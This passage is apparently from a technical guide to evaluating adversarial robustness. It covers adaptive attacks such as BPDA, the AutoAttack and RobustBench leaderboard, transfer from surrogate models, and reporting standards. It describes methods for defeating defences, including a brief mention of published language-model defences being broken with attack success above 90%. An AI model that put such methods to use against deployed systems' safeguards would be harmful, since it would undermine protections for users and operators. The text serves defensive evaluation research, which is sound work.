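To design an adaptive attack, the attacker first works out why ordinary attacks fail on a particular defence. Suppose the defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image. Slightly changing a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the model forwards but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it gives the attack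 a usable direction again. If the defence instead transforms the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random transformations.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods on nine defences that had just been accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

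Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but many of these attacks were weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). One was Yang and colleagues' audio detector, which had done well on Carlini and Wagner's stored speech samples.

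Another defence was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, making the output change abruptly as the input changes. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. A standard set of attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by restarting one of those attacks 30 times. The leaderboard also cites an adaptive attack that reduced the accuracy of another version of the defence to 0.16%.

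The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defences, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

A fixed set can't adapt to a defence, because its makers finished it before they knew which defence it would be used to test. Results for the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, and for the image detectors in RAID, show how much difference adapting to the defence makes.

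### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and two experts may design different ones. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* calls them very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. The leaderboard's answer is to run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, on every model. AutoAttack makes new samples for each model, in this order:

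1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual loss.
2. The same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches by querying the model.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

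The second loss guards against a simple way of hiding gradients. If someone multiplies all of a network's raw class scores z by 100, its answers don't change, but its probabilities round to 0 or 1 and the gradient of the usual loss can vanish. The DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The factor of 100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

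Small choices within an attack can still change how robust a defence appears. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, compares the untargeted and targeted forms of the DLR attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks. On ten of them, the targeted form lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points more than the untargeted form. A dataset containing only the untargeted samples would therefore have overstated the robustness of all ten.

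AutoAttack took 11.8 hours to test one medium-sized defended network on CIFAR-10 with one V100 graphics card. It takes less time on weak models because more images fool the model early and need no further attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computation by using three attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

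#### Who leads, and by which attack

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader at a budget of 8/255 was a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still lists it first. The strongest known attack therefore succeeds on about a fifth of the images that this leading model classifies correctly when they are clean, with changes that people can barely see.

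The second entry is the same network with MeanSparse, an extra operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but PGD with BPDA reduces its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it lists this one as the most robust.

Three entries add something to an existing defended network, which makes it possible to compare each network with and without the addition.

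| Addition | Accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-placed network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A layer that solves a differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks each network did slightly worse with the addition than without it. All these figures are upper bounds, so the true order could still differ, but there is no longer any evidence that the additions help.

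The last row is the most interesting for users of fixed sets. Samples computed on the original network with an existing kind of attack, then transferred to the modified network, lowered its accuracy by seven points more than AutoAttack did with full access. Samples from a well-chosen surrogate can therefore reveal weaknesses in a defence that defeats attacks on its own gradients.

AutoAttack uses the same idea to warn the user when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Gradient attacks have more information and should do at least as well, so a further drop suggests that they aren't working. The k-winners-take-all defence triggered the warning with a drop of more than ten points.

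#### What the leaderboard leaves out

Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, randomised models, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Standard attacks often fail on such models even when the models are not robust. The exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but anyone evaluating a randomised defence such as BaRT has to find another evaluation or design their own attack.

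The budgets are also fixed and the images are simple. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in a real deployment, where an attacker may use a patch, a change of colour or a printed object. Defences also tend to make models less accurate on clean images, which the rankings don't show. Bunzel compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended ones were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

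### Three kinds of test side by side

| | Fixed set | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One forward pass per sample | Hours per model on one graphics card | Computation plus days or weeks of expert work |
| Access needed | The model's answers | The parameters | The parameters and an understanding of the defence |
| Repeatability | Identical inputs every time | Standard deviation below 0.02 points over four random seeds | Depends on who designs the attack |
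| If the model resists | These samples failed | Four strong general attacks failed | A deliberate attempt on this defence failed |

Fixed sets have only a small advantage in repeatability over AutoAttack, whose random choices hardly affect its scores. Results can also vary when the files are identical. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of the same software changed one model's accuracy on 5,000 clean ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points, probably because they resize images slightly differently.

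The methods differ mainly in the resources and access they require. A sensible order is to run the fixed set first, then AutoAttack if the model does well and its parameters are available, and to save the expert's time for defences that withstand both.

### How the surrogate changes the result

Most public image sets come from undefended surrogates, which makes them particularly weak against defended models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measured this weakness in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025). They assembled 98 undefended and 92 defended image classifiers, of which 181 worked with all their attacks. They ran nine attacks on 18 of these as surrogates, then tested the resulting samples on the other 163.

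The table gives the average fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defended surrogates are the least robust, median and most robust of those available, as measured by AutoAttack.

| Surrogate | 12 undefended targets | 66 defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 |
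| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 |

An attack works best when the surrogate and target are of the same kind. The difference is larger still when a tester picks the strongest attack for each kind of surrogate. None of the nine attacks lowered the defended models' accuracy by more than 4.61 points with undefended surrogates, but one lowered it by 17.19 points with the median defended surrogate.

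Samples from undefended surrogates lower the average accuracy of those 66 models only from 88% on clean images to about 85%, so someone who tested with them alone might have concluded that the defences had almost solved the problem. The most effective combination of surrogate and attack lowers the average to 70.5%. Even those samples miss much of the weakness that a direct attack finds, since the 98 defended models in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard average 53.4% under AutoAttack. The two groups of models aren't identical, but they overlap heavily and have nearly the same clean accuracy.

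The ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising lost very little accuracy on DAmageNet. Almost any well-defended network would probably do as well on samples made with an undefended surrogate, so this result should count only as weak evidence that the defence works.

On ImageNet, the pattern was the same but weaker. Adversarial samples made with undefended surrogates lowered defended models' accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and those made with defended surrogates lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4 points.

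It isn't clear that a more robust surrogate is better than a less robust one. Fenaux and colleagues tried another ten defended surrogates, one from each tenth of the ranking, and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, though, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be either chance or a real effect.

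Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached the same conclusion about defended targets in *Defense That Attacks*, using ImageNet, a different attack and a much larger budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained networks correctly classified 48.1% of adversarial samples computed on ordinary networks, but only 13.2% of those computed on other adversarially trained networks.

The two studies disagree about undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that samples from adversarially trained surrogates were also more effective against ordinary networks, reducing their accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for samples from ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found them far less effective. Awad and colleagues' larger budget may explain the difference, because four times the usual ImageNet limit lets an attack make changes large enough to disturb any network. Croce and colleagues, who tested transfer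 between CIFAR-10 models at the usual budget, also found that samples from robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones. Fenaux and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for the budgets that most datasets use.

A dataset maker can avoid the problem by storing samples from both kinds of surrogate and labelling them. An item then counts as correct only if the model resists both kinds of sample.

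### How fixed sets lose their value

A fixed set made from the undefended networks of 2017 was a better test then than it is now, because most models tested on it at the time were of that kind. As defences and architectures change, new models resemble those surrogate networks less.

Publication also gives developers the chance to train on the samples. Proper adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

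and recomputes the inner maximum against the current model throughout training. A developer who trains on a released set instead minimises the average of L(θ, x′, y), where each x′ is a constant that somebody else computed on another model. The model can do very well on those samples while the maximum stays as high as before. Samizade and colleagues' speech detector, which could fail completely on an attack it hadn't been trained on, had learned in much this way.

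A model can be trained on released samples by accident. For example, language models' training data may have included AdvGLUE's public questions. A tester who suspects this can make new samples from the same clean items with the same attack and settings. If the model does much better on the released samples than on the new ones, it has probably learned the released ones.

Keeping the test set hidden, as AdvGLUE does, makes it harder to tune a defence to the samples, but researchers then depend on the organisers to keep running the evaluation. Developers can also tune defences to a method that generates new samples. Croce and colleagues worry that this will happen with AutoAttack, which is one reason their RobustBench leaderboard accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders.

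Compression and resizing can weaken adversarial samples before they reach the model. An adversarial pattern often changes from one pixel to the next, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels part of the pattern. A user who downloads an image set as PNG files, shrinks the images to fit another network and saves them as JPEGs may therefore be testing a much weaker attack. The user can check this by running the processed files through the original surrogate. If it now classifies many of them correctly, the processing has weakened the attack.

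That check requires the surrogate, but links to a dataset's surrogate, or even to its own files, often stop working. A lost file can also be replaced by a different one under the same name, as the two versions of DAmageNet show. RobustBench keeps its collection of networks in its own online storage to guard against this, and the paper puts the cost at $2 a month. Makers of fixed sets could do the same and publish a checksum for each file so users can tell which version they have.

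### Where a fixed set is the right tool

The most obvious use of a fixed set is screening. If a model fails on a few thousand stored samples, a developer can tell that it is weak without running AutoAttack for 12 hours. A developer comparing fifty training runs can discard the bad ones in minutes, provided that the samples come from surrogates similar enough to the models being tested to fool the weak ones.

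A fixed set may be the only practical way to test a closed system. Fenaux and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have no better access than the tester, since companies guard their parameters and can block repeated queries, while a transferred sample needs only one submission. Transfer is then the relevant threat, so a fixed set tests the right kind of attack. The score is still an upper bound on robustness, because a real attacker can choose other surrogates.

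Stored samples also work well for regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work, because these tests need the same inputs each time. If version 2 of a model fails on 60 samples that version 1 resisted, and resists 20 that version 1 failed on, the update has made the model less robust on the set overall, whether or not stronger attacks exist. The comparison is valid only if the developers haven't trained on the samples between versions.

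A forensic investigator with a suspicious file wants to know how someone made it. Labelled pairs show exactly what each known attack changes. The investigator can use them to train a labeller such as TCAB's, or compare the file's oddities with those that known tools produce. Recognising an attack is useful if people use it, even if it is easy to defeat.

A fixed set can also reveal flaws in a stronger test. If transferred samples fool a model that a direct attack can't, the direct attack isn't working properly, as happened with the differential-equation layer. Running a stored set alongside AutoAttack takes very little extra compute and can catch this kind of failure.

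### What to report

Someone who publishes a score on a fixed set should state:

- the dataset's name, version and number of pairs, with a checksum if there is one
- the attack, its settings and its budget, and whether the budget matches what the defence claims to resist
- every surrogate, and whether it was defended
- how the samples were processed, and how many still fool the surrogate afterwards
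- the model's results on both halves of each pair, item by item if possible, with the denominator of any success rate
- how anyone checked that the correct answers stayed the same, and for language models which judge scored the replies
- whether the model or its developers could have seen the samples before
- any direct or adaptive attack on the same model, or the fact that there was none.

For an invented image classifier, the result might read: "The model classified 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. It also classified the adversarial versions of 360 of those 900 correctly, so the attack success rate is 60%. The adversarial samples were made with PGD at 8/255 on one undefended ResNet-50, which still misclassifies 97% of them after resizing. We did not train our model on these samples. Its accuracy under the worst attack at this budget is at most 36% on these 1,000 images, and we have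 not attacked it directly."
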